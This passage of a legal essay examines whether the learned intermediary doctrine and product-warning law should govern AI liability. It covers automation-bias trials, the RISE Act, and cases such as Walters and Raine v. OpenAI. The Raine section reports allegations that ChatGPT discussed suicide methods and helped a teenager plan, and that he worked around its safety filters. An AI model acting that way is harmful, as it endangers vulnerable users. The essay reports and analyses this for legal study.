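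The decision put West Virginia in a minority, but estimates of the minority's size differed. Davis found that only 22 states had adopted the doctrine for prescription drugs through their highest court or legislature. An earlier count of 48 states also included rulings by lower courts and federal courts' predictions of what state courts would do.

The West Virginia Legislature reversed the ruling with *SB 15* (2016), which requires a patient with a warning claim to prove that the maker acted unreasonably in failing to warn health-care providers who could have reduced the risk. West Virginia became the 38th state to adopt the doctrine, according to WLF's *West Virginia Legislatively Recognizes the Learned Intermediary Doctrine* (2016).

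Mondaq's *New and Noteworthy* points out that the statute follows the Restatement but omits its exceptions. Read literally, the statute could leave a patient at a mass vaccination clinic without a warning claim, because there may be no provider in a position to reduce her risk. The statute also says the legislature wants to "allow the development" of the doctrine, which may let courts avoid that result.

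### When a hospital buys the product

The doctor who uses expensive equipment is often not the one who buys it. The Washington Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc* (Owens, 2017). Intuitive makes the da Vinci, a robot that surgeons control remotely to operate through small incisions. Harrison Medical Center bought one, and in 2008 a surgeon there, Scott Bildsten, used it to remove Fred Taylor's prostate.

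Intuitive had advised surgeons to begin with simple cases, choose patients with a body mass index below 30, avoid patients with earlier lower abdominal surgery, and tilt the patient steeply with the head down. Taylor had a body mass index of 39 and had undergone three such operations, and because of his weight, Bildsten did not tilt him steeply. This was Bildsten's first unsupervised robotic prostate operation. Taylor suffered a torn rectal wall and other serious complications, could no longer walk unaided, and died about four years later.

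A jury found that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning Bildsten. But the Washington Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge had not told the jury that Intuitive also had to warn the hospital. State law requires warnings "with the product", and the hospital was the buyer. The learned intermediary doctrine did not excuse Intuitive from warning the hospital, since a surgeon's job is to inform patients, not to pass a manufacturer's warnings to the hospital.

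The hospital controlled a different part of the risk, because it decided which surgeons could use the robot. Harrison required two supervised operations, and two other Washington hospitals required three and four. Experts testified that surgeons needed 150 to 250 operations to become confident with the robot. A hospital that knew the risks could have set a stricter requirement.

Miller (2017), in *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers’ Duty to Warn*, calls the ruling a "significant and unwarranted expansion". It is fair to ask whether warning Harrison, the hospital, would have changed anything, and the new trial would have had to address that. But the facts support the court's reasoning. Bildsten knew that Taylor was not an ideal candidate and went ahead, so repeating the warning to him would probably have achieved little, but the hospital could have prevented him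 from operating unsupervised.

The court also held that strict liability, not negligence, governs whether warnings for such devices are adequate. At the new trial, Intuitive therefore faced a stricter standard and a second duty.

### Would a better warning have changed anything?

Michelle Himes received electroconvulsive therapy 26 times with a device made by Somatics, after at least nine medicines had failed to help her severe depression. She said she had heard only about the risk of short-term memory loss, and that the treatment had left her with permanent brain damage and severe amnesia. Her doctor testified that he would have recommended the treatment even if Somatics had warned him of those risks. Somatics argued that this ended her case, since a stronger warning would not have changed the prescription.

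The California Supreme Court disagreed unanimously. Patients can refuse what their doctors recommend, so a patient can prove causation by showing two things:

- The doctor would have passed the stronger warning on.
- An objectively prudent person in her position would then have declined the treatment, even though the doctor still recommended it.

The test is objective because an injured patient may sincerely but wrongly believe that she would have refused the treatment. The jury can still consider her circumstances, such as how ill she was and which other treatments she had tried. Groban accepts that prudent patients may rarely refuse a last-resort treatment that their doctors think necessary to save their lives. The court left it to the federal courts to decide whether Himes's case was an exception.

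Boranian (2024), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device makers, objects that the ruling will cause confusion and "outright speculation". Jurors do have to imagine a conversation that never happened and how a reasonable patient would have responded. But Somatics's test also depends on a hypothetical, and the doctor answering it may want to defend the original decision. That test would also let a maker escape liability for omitting a serious risk whenever the doctor would have prescribed the treatment anyway. The California test gives makers more reason to disclose risks that matter to patients but would not change a doctor's recommendation.

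### Buyers who are not doctors

A related rule covers suppliers outside medicine that sell dangerous materials to knowledgeable businesses. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), the California Supreme Court considered a company that had supplied asbestos to Johns-Manville, which used it to make pipes. William Webb handled the pipes at work and later developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos.

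Under this sophisticated intermediary rule, a supplier can meet its duty to people further down the chain by satisfying two conditions. It must either warn the buyer adequately or sell to a buyer that it knows is aware of the danger or should be. It must also actually and reasonably rely on the buyer to warn the people who will be exposed. Courts consider how serious the danger is, how likely the buyer is to pass the warning on, and whether the supplier could practically have warned users itself. Johns-Manville's expertise alone did not protect Special Electric, because Special Electric had not shown that it met both conditions.

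Once a drug maker has adequately warned the doctor, it does not have to show that the doctor was likely to tell the patient. Groban describes the learned intermediary doctrine as a definition of whom the maker must warn, rather than a defence that it has to establish. It makes sense to require less of a drug maker than of an asbestos supplier because a doctor has a professional duty to inform patients and act in their interests. A manufacturer that buys asbestos may know just as much about the danger, but it might save money by not warning its workers and customers.

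### Claims about the design

The learned intermediary doctrine covers only the duty to warn. Even if the maker gave the doctor a perfect warning, the patient can still claim that the maker should have designed a safer product, unless another rule blocks the claim, as federal preemption does for many medical devices.

The Restatement makes design claims over prescription products very hard to win. Under section 6(c), a drug or device has a defective design only if reasonable health-care providers who knew its risks and benefits would not prescribe it to any class of patients. A drug that is too dangerous for most people passes this test if it is worth prescribing to one group. For ordinary products, courts usually ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger.

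George Conk argued that section 6(c) effectively immunizes drug makers from liability for defective design. Henderson and Twerski (2001), who had helped to draft the section, defended it in *Drug Designs Are Different*. Doctors can match a risky drug to the patients who benefit from it, which is a good reason not to condemn the drug for the harm it would do to others. But matching does not protect the patients who need the drug from risks that the maker could have reduced while keeping the same benefit. States that apply the ordinary design test give makers more reason to look for safer designs.

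## Can deployers and professionals do for AI what doctors do for drugs?

If courts extended the learned intermediary doctrine to AI, a developer that adequately warned the professional using its system would not have to warn the patient or client. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* argues that the doctrine may still protect developers when the AI assists a doctor, for example by flagging drug interactions in a patient's record.

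*AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, finds little case law on injuries involving AI tools and no clear framework for claims against developers. *Machine learning in medicine* describes a 2018 case in which ordinary decision-support software recommended two weight-loss drugs that were unsafe for the patient. Her doctor prescribed them and she died. A medical expert blamed the doctor for failing to act as a learned intermediary between the software and the patient. The trial court ruled for both the doctor and the software company, partly because the expert knew too little about programming, but an appeal succeeded.

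### A radiologist, a clinic and a chatbot

The doctrine makes sense for AI only if the deployer understands how the system fails, sees its individual outputs, is free to reject them, and can warn the people they affect.

A radiologist reading a brain scan that an AI has flagged comes closest to the role doctors play for drugs. She has trained for years to read scans, and she can overrule the software and explain the uncertainty in her report. Her ability to check the AI against the scan seems more important than whether she can follow its reasoning. Some scholars doubt that a doctor can act as an intermediary for a system whose reasoning she cannot follow, but doctors already prescribe some drugs without anyone fully understanding how they work.

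A doctor has less information to judge by when a language model summarises a long medical record and cites studies for its advice. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* argues that when a model invents a fluent chain of evidence, the developer can detect the failure better than a clinician can under realistic working conditions. The American Medical Association's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* notes that software companies often build AI into record systems without making doctors aware of it. It also warns that a doctor who pleads ignorance of a tool will probably weaken her defence.

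The clinic with the booking agent is in a much worse position. Suppose the agent handles 300 messages a day and a nurse needs a minute to check each one. Checking them all would take five hours, which is the work the clinic bought the agent to avoid. If the nurse reads one message in ten, she misses about 90% of the mistakes and finds the rest after the agent has acted. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) warns that an agent's error can carry over into its later steps, and cites research showing that people are especially likely to skip checks under mental strain.

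The clinic employs doctors, but they don't decide on each booking individually. This resembles the mass vaccination clinics, where courts required the vaccine maker to warn patients directly. A florist or landlord running a similar agent lacks a doctor's medical knowledge and professional duty. For such firms, the rule for asbestos suppliers is a better model than the rule for drug makers, because it requires the supplier to show that it reasonably relied on the buyer to pass on the warning.

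A person who asks a consumer chatbot about chest pain has no intermediary. Winston & Strawn suggest that the doctrine's rationale might extend to AI acting on its own, so that a drug maker could rely on the AI instead of a doctor to pass on warnings. But a patient whose doctor fails to pass on a warning can sue the doctor for malpractice. Because she cannot sue a chatbot, she would need a claim against the company behind it, and courts have not decided whether such a company owes a doctor's standard of care.

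### What doctors do when the AI is wrong

Even a radiologist can protect patients from an AI's mistakes only if she notices them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong answer, makes her less likely to notice them.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors given error-free advice. The adjusted difference was 14 points. If all of it came from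 the three cases with planted errors, the doctors given flawed advice scored about 28 points lower on those cases.

That is a problem for a rule that relies on warnings. A general warning that the AI can be wrong would give a doctor much less information than the 20 hours of training did. A specific warning, such as a list of conditions that the model often misses, might work better. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped.

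*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examined an AI system that cites sources for its answers. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology answered multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the system's answers and citations and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

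The risk was concentrated in 48 decisions where the doctor had started out right and the AI was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support for the AI's answer in its citations, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a citation supported it. The numbers are small, and the doctors judged the citations themselves, so some may have rated a source generously because the answer had already persuaded them. Still, the citations, which are meant to help doctors check the AI, seem to have made its errors more convincing.

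Wrong AI suggestions can mislead radiologists too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The experiment shows how strongly wrong suggestions can sway radiologists, but it doesn't measure how often this harms patients, because 12 errors in 40 is far more than a hospital would tolerate.

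Some evidence is more reassuring. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations and pathologists harmfully adopted its error in 12. Those 12 were 0.2% of all observations, but 10% of those the AI got wrong. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from real consultations with and without a chatbot's help, and found no sign that doctors were copying its output. That trial did not test whether the doctors would have caught a serious error.

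More explanation from a model does not reliably help doctors catch its mistakes. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that showing doctors a model's reasoning did not undo the effect of its misleading answers. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises randomised trials from 2025 and 2026 in which doctors working with a language model did not always outperform the model alone. They should have done better than the model if they reliably caught its mistakes without adding their own.

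Suppose an AI gives a wrong answer in 200 cases that doctors would have judged correctly alone. If the doctors follow it in 10% of those cases, the error affects 20 patients. At 35%, the overall rate in Chanda and colleagues' study, it affects 70. The developer could reduce that number by making the model more accurate, but it has less reason to do so under a rule that treats the doctor as a sufficient safeguard.

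### How jurors judge doctors who overrule AI

A doctor may be formally free to reject an AI's advice but still fear what a jury would think. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a much larger one, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new participants in 2023.

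| The doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts advice to give standard care | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Accepts advice to give nonstandard care | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Rejects advice to give nonstandard care | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Rejects advice to give standard care | 3.87 | 4.74 |

Doctors who rejected standard advice received the lowest ratings both times. Doctors who rejected unusual advice and gave standard care instead gained no protection from doing so. Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. These doctors, too, thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it.

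The same pattern appears in radiology. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes an experiment in which a team led by Brown University researchers asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. With no AI in the story, 56.3% sided with the patient. When an AI had also missed the bleed, 50% did, which was not a statistically significant difference. When the AI had caught it, 72.9% did, but this fell to 48.8% if jurors also learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false alarms. Disclosing error rates had a weaker effect in a second case, about a missed cancer. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Michael Bernstein, the study's lead author, suggests that people often assume AI "gets everything perfect".

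People's judgments also depended on the radiologist's routine. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment with 282 people. When the radiologist read a scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, and saw no bleed, nearly 75% found a breach of the duty of care. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the AI's result.

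These experiments were brief and online, with no opposing lawyers or jury deliberation. If real juries behave similarly, doctors would protect themselves by following standard AI advice and ordering more tests whenever an AI flags something. With a tool whose flags are wrong half the time, half of those tests would be unnecessary. Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, warns that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of follow-up care, and everyone pays more for healthcare. Reading each scan twice, first without the AI, is a better habit because the radiologist forms her own opinion before the AI can influence it, but it takes time.

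All ten doctors interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) worried that relying uncritically on AI could count as negligence. One said that responsibility for a prescription was "still 100% on me". Some saw consulting other specialists before prescribing as a form of protection, and one worried about the legal effect of recording whether they had accepted the AI's advice. In *It's still 100% on me* (2026), doctors wanted AI tools to display professional and hospital guidelines, partly because following guidelines helps protect them from liability.

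These pressures could improve AI tools, because doctors who have to follow up every flag have a reason to buy tools with fewer false alarms. Published error rates could also help those doctors in court. But when a doctor follows an AI's recommendation of standard care and the patient is harmed, jurors tend to see the doctor's decision as reasonable. If the law also shielded the developer, the patient might recover nothing from either. Jurors may also blame the software itself, as a third of participants did in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), although software cannot pay damages.

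### The RISE Act

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced a bill that would give developers a shield of this kind, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act. It would make a developer immune from civil liability for an AI product's errors when a learned professional, such as a doctor, lawyer or engineer, uses the product to serve a client. The developer would have to meet these conditions:

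- Before deployment, it publishes a model card, which describes the training data, tests, performance, intended uses and limitations.
- It also publishes the model specification, which includes the hidden instructions that shape the product's behaviour and any guiding document used in training. It may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing.
- It gives professionals clear documentation of known limitations, failure modes and appropriate uses.
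- It updates these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a significant new failure.

Under the bill, a developer that misses the 30-day deadline would lose its immunity only for later harm that the delay causes. The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct, and patients and clients could still sue for fraud or knowing misrepresentation. Otherwise, the bill would override state law.

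In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), the senator's office argues that differing state rules discourage investment in AI for professionals, even when trained people use it responsibly. The bill would give developers predictable rules and professionals the information they need to choose tools, while leaving professionals responsible for their advice. Offering developers immunity in exchange for disclosure has some merit, because a hospital cannot easily find out what instructions shape the AI its doctors use. Licensed professionals are also more likely than ordinary users to be insured.

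However, the bill goes much further than the learned intermediary doctrine, because it would also block claims over a product's design. Suppose a developer knows that its tool misses one in ten small brain bleeds and that an improvement costing $5,000 per hospital would halve the misses. The developer could document the weakness, leave out the improvement and remain immune, unless a court found that reckless.

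The deadline would also let a developer that discovered a dangerous fault on March 1 wait until March 31 to disclose it. The developer would keep its immunity for injuries to patients in the meantime, unless the delay was reckless. And because the deadline runs from when the developer "discovers" the fault, a developer that does not look for faults has nothing new to report. In California, by contrast, a drug maker can be liable for failing to warn of a risk that it should have known about. The bill also measures a model card partly against those of "industry peers", so the less the industry discloses, the less each developer has to disclose. A developer that prefers secrecy can publish nothing and accept ordinary liability.

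The definition of a learned professional could limit the shield considerably, because it covers only licensed individuals who exercise "independent professional judgment" when using tools. An injured patient could argue that a doctor who accepted the AI's answer without thinking did not qualify, so the developer should lose its immunity where automation bias caused the harm. The bill leaves that question open. The shield would probably not cover the clinic's booking agent, because no licensed individual uses the agent's answers to make a judgment about each patient.

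The bill would have taken effect on December 1, 2025, but Congress has not passed it. PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* shows it still before the Senate Commerce Committee. It will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first.

American Medical Association policy, reprinted in the association's *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), would place liability on whoever is best able to know an AI system's risks and prevent harm. Under the policy, a hospital or insurer that requires doctors to use a system, and thereby prevents them from reducing the risk, should bear the liability. It also says doctors who had no reason to know of safety concerns should not be liable for the system's performance. The association represents doctors and has an obvious interest in moving liability away from them, but its test at least depends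 on who can prevent the harm.

### Developers who accept liability

The association's policy also states that developers of autonomous medical AI must accept liability for misdiagnoses and system failures. Digital Diagnostics already does so for IDx-DR, which in 2018 became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised. The system photographs a patient's retinas in an ordinary clinic and determines whether she has diabetic eye disease. *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* explains that only patients with an abnormal result go on to an eye specialist.

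*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that an AI system for detecting retinal disease found 87.2% of cases in its main trials. At that rate, it would miss about 128 of every 1,000 patients with the disease. A family doctor who cannot read retinal images has no way to catch those misses. The manufacturer therefore accepts liability by contract, which the review calls an "exceptional arrangement". The system also has malpractice insurance, according to *Introducing Artificial Intelligence Training in Medical Education*.

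Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company, and colleagues have argued for this as a general rule. According to *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms*, they think makers should be liable for autonomous AI that clinicians use properly and for its approved purpose. Clinicians should remain liable when the AI only assists them and they can evaluate its output independently. Abràmoff has a commercial interest in reassuring clinics, but the distinction is sensible because it depends on whether clinicians can check the AI's output.

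It also gives developers a way to shift liability to doctors. A developer could have a doctor approve each result and call the system assistive, even if the doctor had only a few seconds to look. The experiments on automation bias suggest that such approval might do little for patients. Courts would need to ask whether the doctor had the time, information and freedom to disagree.

In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot that goes beyond diagnosis and lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and depression. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each medication category, after which the company samples 10% of cases for safety, according to Fortune (2026). Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance for the AI, and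 its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told IT Brief UK that "we will take the risk".

The promise does not settle what the company would owe in court. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts had not decided whether the company behind such a system bears a prescribing doctor's responsibility. It is also too early to credit liability with making the system safer, because early renewals are reviewed as part of a state-supervised pilot.

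Both companies sell a system for a narrow task, which makes the risk easier to measure and insure. The developer of a general-purpose model would find it much harder to make the same promise for every doctor, lawyer and engineer who uses it. It could make that promise for particular products, such as a tool for reading brain scans, where it can test the error rate and specify how customers should use it. If another company builds that product on its model and accepts liability to patients, the model's developer will pay only if its contract with that company requires it to cover some of the cost.

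## Can a warning to the user take the place of a safer design?

Digital Diagnostics and Doctronic have promised to pay when their medical systems make mistakes. Most AI developers instead tell users that mistakes happen. A notice under a chatbot's text box costs almost nothing, and if courts accept it as sufficient, the developer has little legal reason to spend money on making the system safer.

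A user who is hurt after ignoring a warning can still argue that the warning was inadequate, or that the developer should have built a safer system regardless of the warning. Courts treat failure to warn and design defect as separate claims, and a developer can win on one and lose on the other.

### What counts as an adequate warning

In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff generally has to show that the maker knew or should have known of a risk, that it did not give an adequate warning, and that such a warning would have prevented the injury. The maker does not have to warn of a danger that is obvious or that the user already knows about.

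The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from a case about Tesla's Autopilot, explains how Florida courts judge whether a warning is adequate. The warning must make the possible consequences clear and be strong enough to make a reasonable person careful. A statement that tells people how to use a product, but not what could happen if they use it differently, is an instruction, not a warning. The message "Please use this assistant for scheduling only" on the clinic's booking agent would be an instruction. A warning would tell patients that the agent may not recognise a heart attack, and that anyone with chest pain could die if they wait for its reply instead of calling an ambulance.

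The hardest part of a warning claim is often proving that a better warning would have helped, because the user may be dead or may not know what she would have done. Courts in some states, including New Jersey and Texas, therefore presume that she would have read and followed an adequate warning. The maker can rebut this heeding presumption, for example by showing that she ignored similar warnings. California courts have generally declined to adopt it, which makes warning claims harder to win in the state where many of the suits against AI companies are pending.

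In Florida, a user who never read a warning usually cannot claim that its wording was inadequate. The exception is when the maker is to blame for her not reading it, perhaps by putting the warning where few people would look.

### Why a warning does not excuse an unsafe design

In the United States, the second Restatement of Torts, published in 1965, let a seller assume that users would read and follow its warning, and a product that was safe for people who did so was not defective. Under comment l to section 2 of the Restatement (Third), by contrast, a maker that can reasonably design a risk out of a product must do so instead of relying on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. The comment explains that a warning may not reach users, and that users may be inattentive or have little motivation to follow it. If no safer design is reasonably available, an adequate warning will normally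 be enough.

The Texas Supreme Court adopted this approach in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic tried to fit a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch wheel, and the tyre exploded. A label on the tyre warned him, in words and a picture, never to do this. The maker still lost, because rival manufacturers already used a stronger design that would probably have prevented the explosion.

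The same reasoning applies to the clinic's agent. The emergency check costs $5,000 and cuts the agent's expected harm from $20,000 a year to $5,000. Suppose a free warning persuades a quarter of patients with urgent symptoms to call an ambulance instead. The warning alone would cut the expected harm to $15,000. Adding the check would cut it to $3,750, so the check would still prevent $11,250 of harm for $5,000. The check would cost more than the harm it prevents only if more than two-thirds of these patients heeded the warning.

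If the warning were a complete defence, the developer would leave out the check and the patients would bear the remaining $15,000. Under comment l, the patients could still argue that a reasonable developer would have included the check.

### How people respond to AI disclaimers

How well a warning can replace a safer design depends heavily on how many people act on it. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But...*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers included first-person doubts, such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal doubts, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

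In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested three ways of discouraging people from trusting a language model too much, including a general disclaimer. Four hundred participants answered logic questions or estimated quantities in images, then saw the model's advice and could revise their answers. The interventions reduced excessive reliance but generally did not make people better at judging when to rely on the model.

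A notice that looks the same beside every answer doesn't help the user tell which answers are wrong. If a model is wrong 2% of the time, the notice is irrelevant to 98 answers out of 100 and doesn't identify the other two. A warning that appears only when the model is likely to be wrong would be more useful, but the developer would have to build a system that can detect those cases. Such a warning would itself be a design feature, and may cost as much as other design features.

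Developers have also been warning less. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma et al., 2025) found medical disclaimers in about 26% of language models' answers to health questions in 2022 and in about 1% in 2025. The models became more accurate over the same period, so users had more reason to trust them but saw fewer reminders that an answer could still be wrong.

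These experiments involved low stakes, and a person with chest pain might pay more attention. But in the Pakistani trial, planted errors misled even doctors trained to question AI answers.

### Walters v. OpenAI

Disclaimers have nonetheless helped OpenAI win a lawsuit. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT invented an allegation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from the group. Riehl was suspicious and found within 90 minutes that it was false. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

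In May 2025 the court granted OpenAI summary judgment, so it won without a trial. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) sets out three independent grounds for the decision: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had suffered no recoverable damages.

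The disclaimers mattered mainly to the first ground. OpenAI had repeatedly warned Riehl that ChatGPT could be wrong, and he knew from experience that it sometimes produced what the judge called "flat-out fictional responses" (quoted in Goldman, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). According to AEI, he had also received more specific warnings from ChatGPT that it could not open the link he had given it and had no information about the period when the complaint was filed.

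Walters had argued that a company should not escape liability for false statements by adding disclaimers. His lawyers compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who starts with "I don't know if this is true or not, but", according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025). The comparison has some force because people often believe gossip despite such openings, but it did not fit this case because Riehl had not believed the allegation.

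Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing a system it knew would make things up. The judge replied that this would amount to strict liability, because no amount of care could have protected the company. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in its efforts to prevent errors, and Walters offered no contrary evidence. Goldman sees a problem with relying on industry practice, because a company as dominant as OpenAI largely sets the standard courts will judge it by.

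The case is a weak precedent for disclaimers in general. A false statement about Walters could hurt him only if a reader believed it or passed it on, so warning Riehl also protected Walters. Most injuries to third parties do not depend on whether the user believes or repeats what the AI says. Even in this case, if Riehl had believed the allegation and published it, the disclaimers would not have helped Walters, whose reputation would have suffered among people who had never seen them. Tedone also expects the argument that reasonable users do not take AI output as fact to become harder to make as the systems become more accurate and more people use them at work.

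### Raine v. OpenAI

In *Raine*, OpenAI blames the user for breaking its rules. Adam Raine was 16 when he killed himself in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* pleads defective design and failure to warn as separate claims, each under both strict liability and negligence. It alleges that his death was the predictable result of deliberate design choices.

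OpenAI replied in November 2025 that Adam had misused ChatGPT, broken its terms of use and deliberately worked around its safety filters. Its lawyers also said the model had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. The company relies on a usage policy that bars using ChatGPT for "suicide or self-harm", as PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, said in a statement quoted by Carrier Management (2025) that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

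In California, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI's policy is evidence against it on that point, since a company does not usually prohibit something it cannot foresee. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide in Adam's messages, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. If that is right, OpenAI had information about this user as well as the general risk. Foreseeable misuse can still reduce an award, so the defence may help OpenAI even if it does not end the case.

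The policy is also a poor warning. A teenager who reads it learns which uses are prohibited, but nothing about what long conversations with a chatbot might do to someone in distress. Suicidal people are among the least likely to be protected by a rule or a reminder, because the risk comes partly from their own state of mind.

The 100 referrals are better evidence for OpenAI, since they reached Adam when he needed them. But the complaint alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and went on to discuss methods and help him plan. A model can recommend a helpline and then continue the conversation, so the design question is whether OpenAI could reasonably have made ChatGPT stop, or alerted someone. After the family sued, the company announced parental controls and alerts for parents when a teenager seems to be in distress, according to ThePrint. The announcement makes it harder to argue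 that nothing more was feasible, though it does not prove that the earlier design was defective.

No jury has heard the case. In February 2026 the California courts grouped it with other suits under the title "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases" (McWaters and Stubblefield, *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*, 2026).

A company can use its terms of use to cap what it owes, as well as to prohibit misuse. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would stop developers from unreasonably limiting their liability by contract. It would also create a federal right to sue developers over designs and warnings, according to the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. Even without the bill, a user's agreement with a developer generally cannot take away the rights of a third party who did not agree to it.

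### Design claims against software

In May 2025, the court in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* let a mother pursue both design and warning claims over her son's death. It treated the chatbot app as a product only where her claims concerned defects in the app, not the ideas or expressions in its conversations. It found that the company could owe a duty of care because it had allegedly released the app knowing of the danger and was in a position to control it.

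The app displayed a reminder that everything its characters said was made up. That might stop a user from relying on a character for facts, but it does little for a teenager who is emotionally dependent on one. The chatbots also allegedly presented themselves as real people or licensed professionals, and the court let a consumer protection claim proceed on that basis, according to Bloomberg Government. A small notice is unlikely to outweigh months of conversation that contradicts it.

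The court also allowed claims against Google, which had supplied computing infrastructure for the app. In July 2025 the court refused to let the defendants appeal early. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, so no jury will decide whether the app was defective or whether the reminder was adequate.

A jury did decide a design claim in March 2026, in a case about social media addiction. It found that the companies behind Instagram and YouTube had negligently designed and operated their platforms, and that this was a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff. A California judge had ruled in 2023 that social media platforms were not products under product liability law, but had allowed negligence claims to continue. So the plaintiff could win without persuading the court that software is a product. Whether chatbots count as products may therefore matter less than it seemed to after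 *Garcia*.

In the related federal litigation, plaintiffs object to features such as continuous scrolling, which they say lead to compulsive use. A warning is poor protection against this risk too, because a user may understand that an endless feed is hard to put down and still be unable to stop, whereas the company could make the feed end. One trial verdict does not settle the law, and a chatbot differs from a feed because much of the alleged harm comes from its words. OpenAI and other developers are likely to argue that claims about chatbots concern speech, not design.

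### Benavides v. Tesla

The fullest test of these arguments so far concerns a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on along a rural road in Key Largo, Florida. He was pressing the accelerator and travelling at 62 mph, above the 45 mph limit that Autopilot sets on such roads. He dropped his phone and reached down for it, and the car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV. The SUV struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

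Drivers' families had brought the earlier suits over Autopilot deaths. This was the first in which the victim was a third party, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

#### Tesla's warnings

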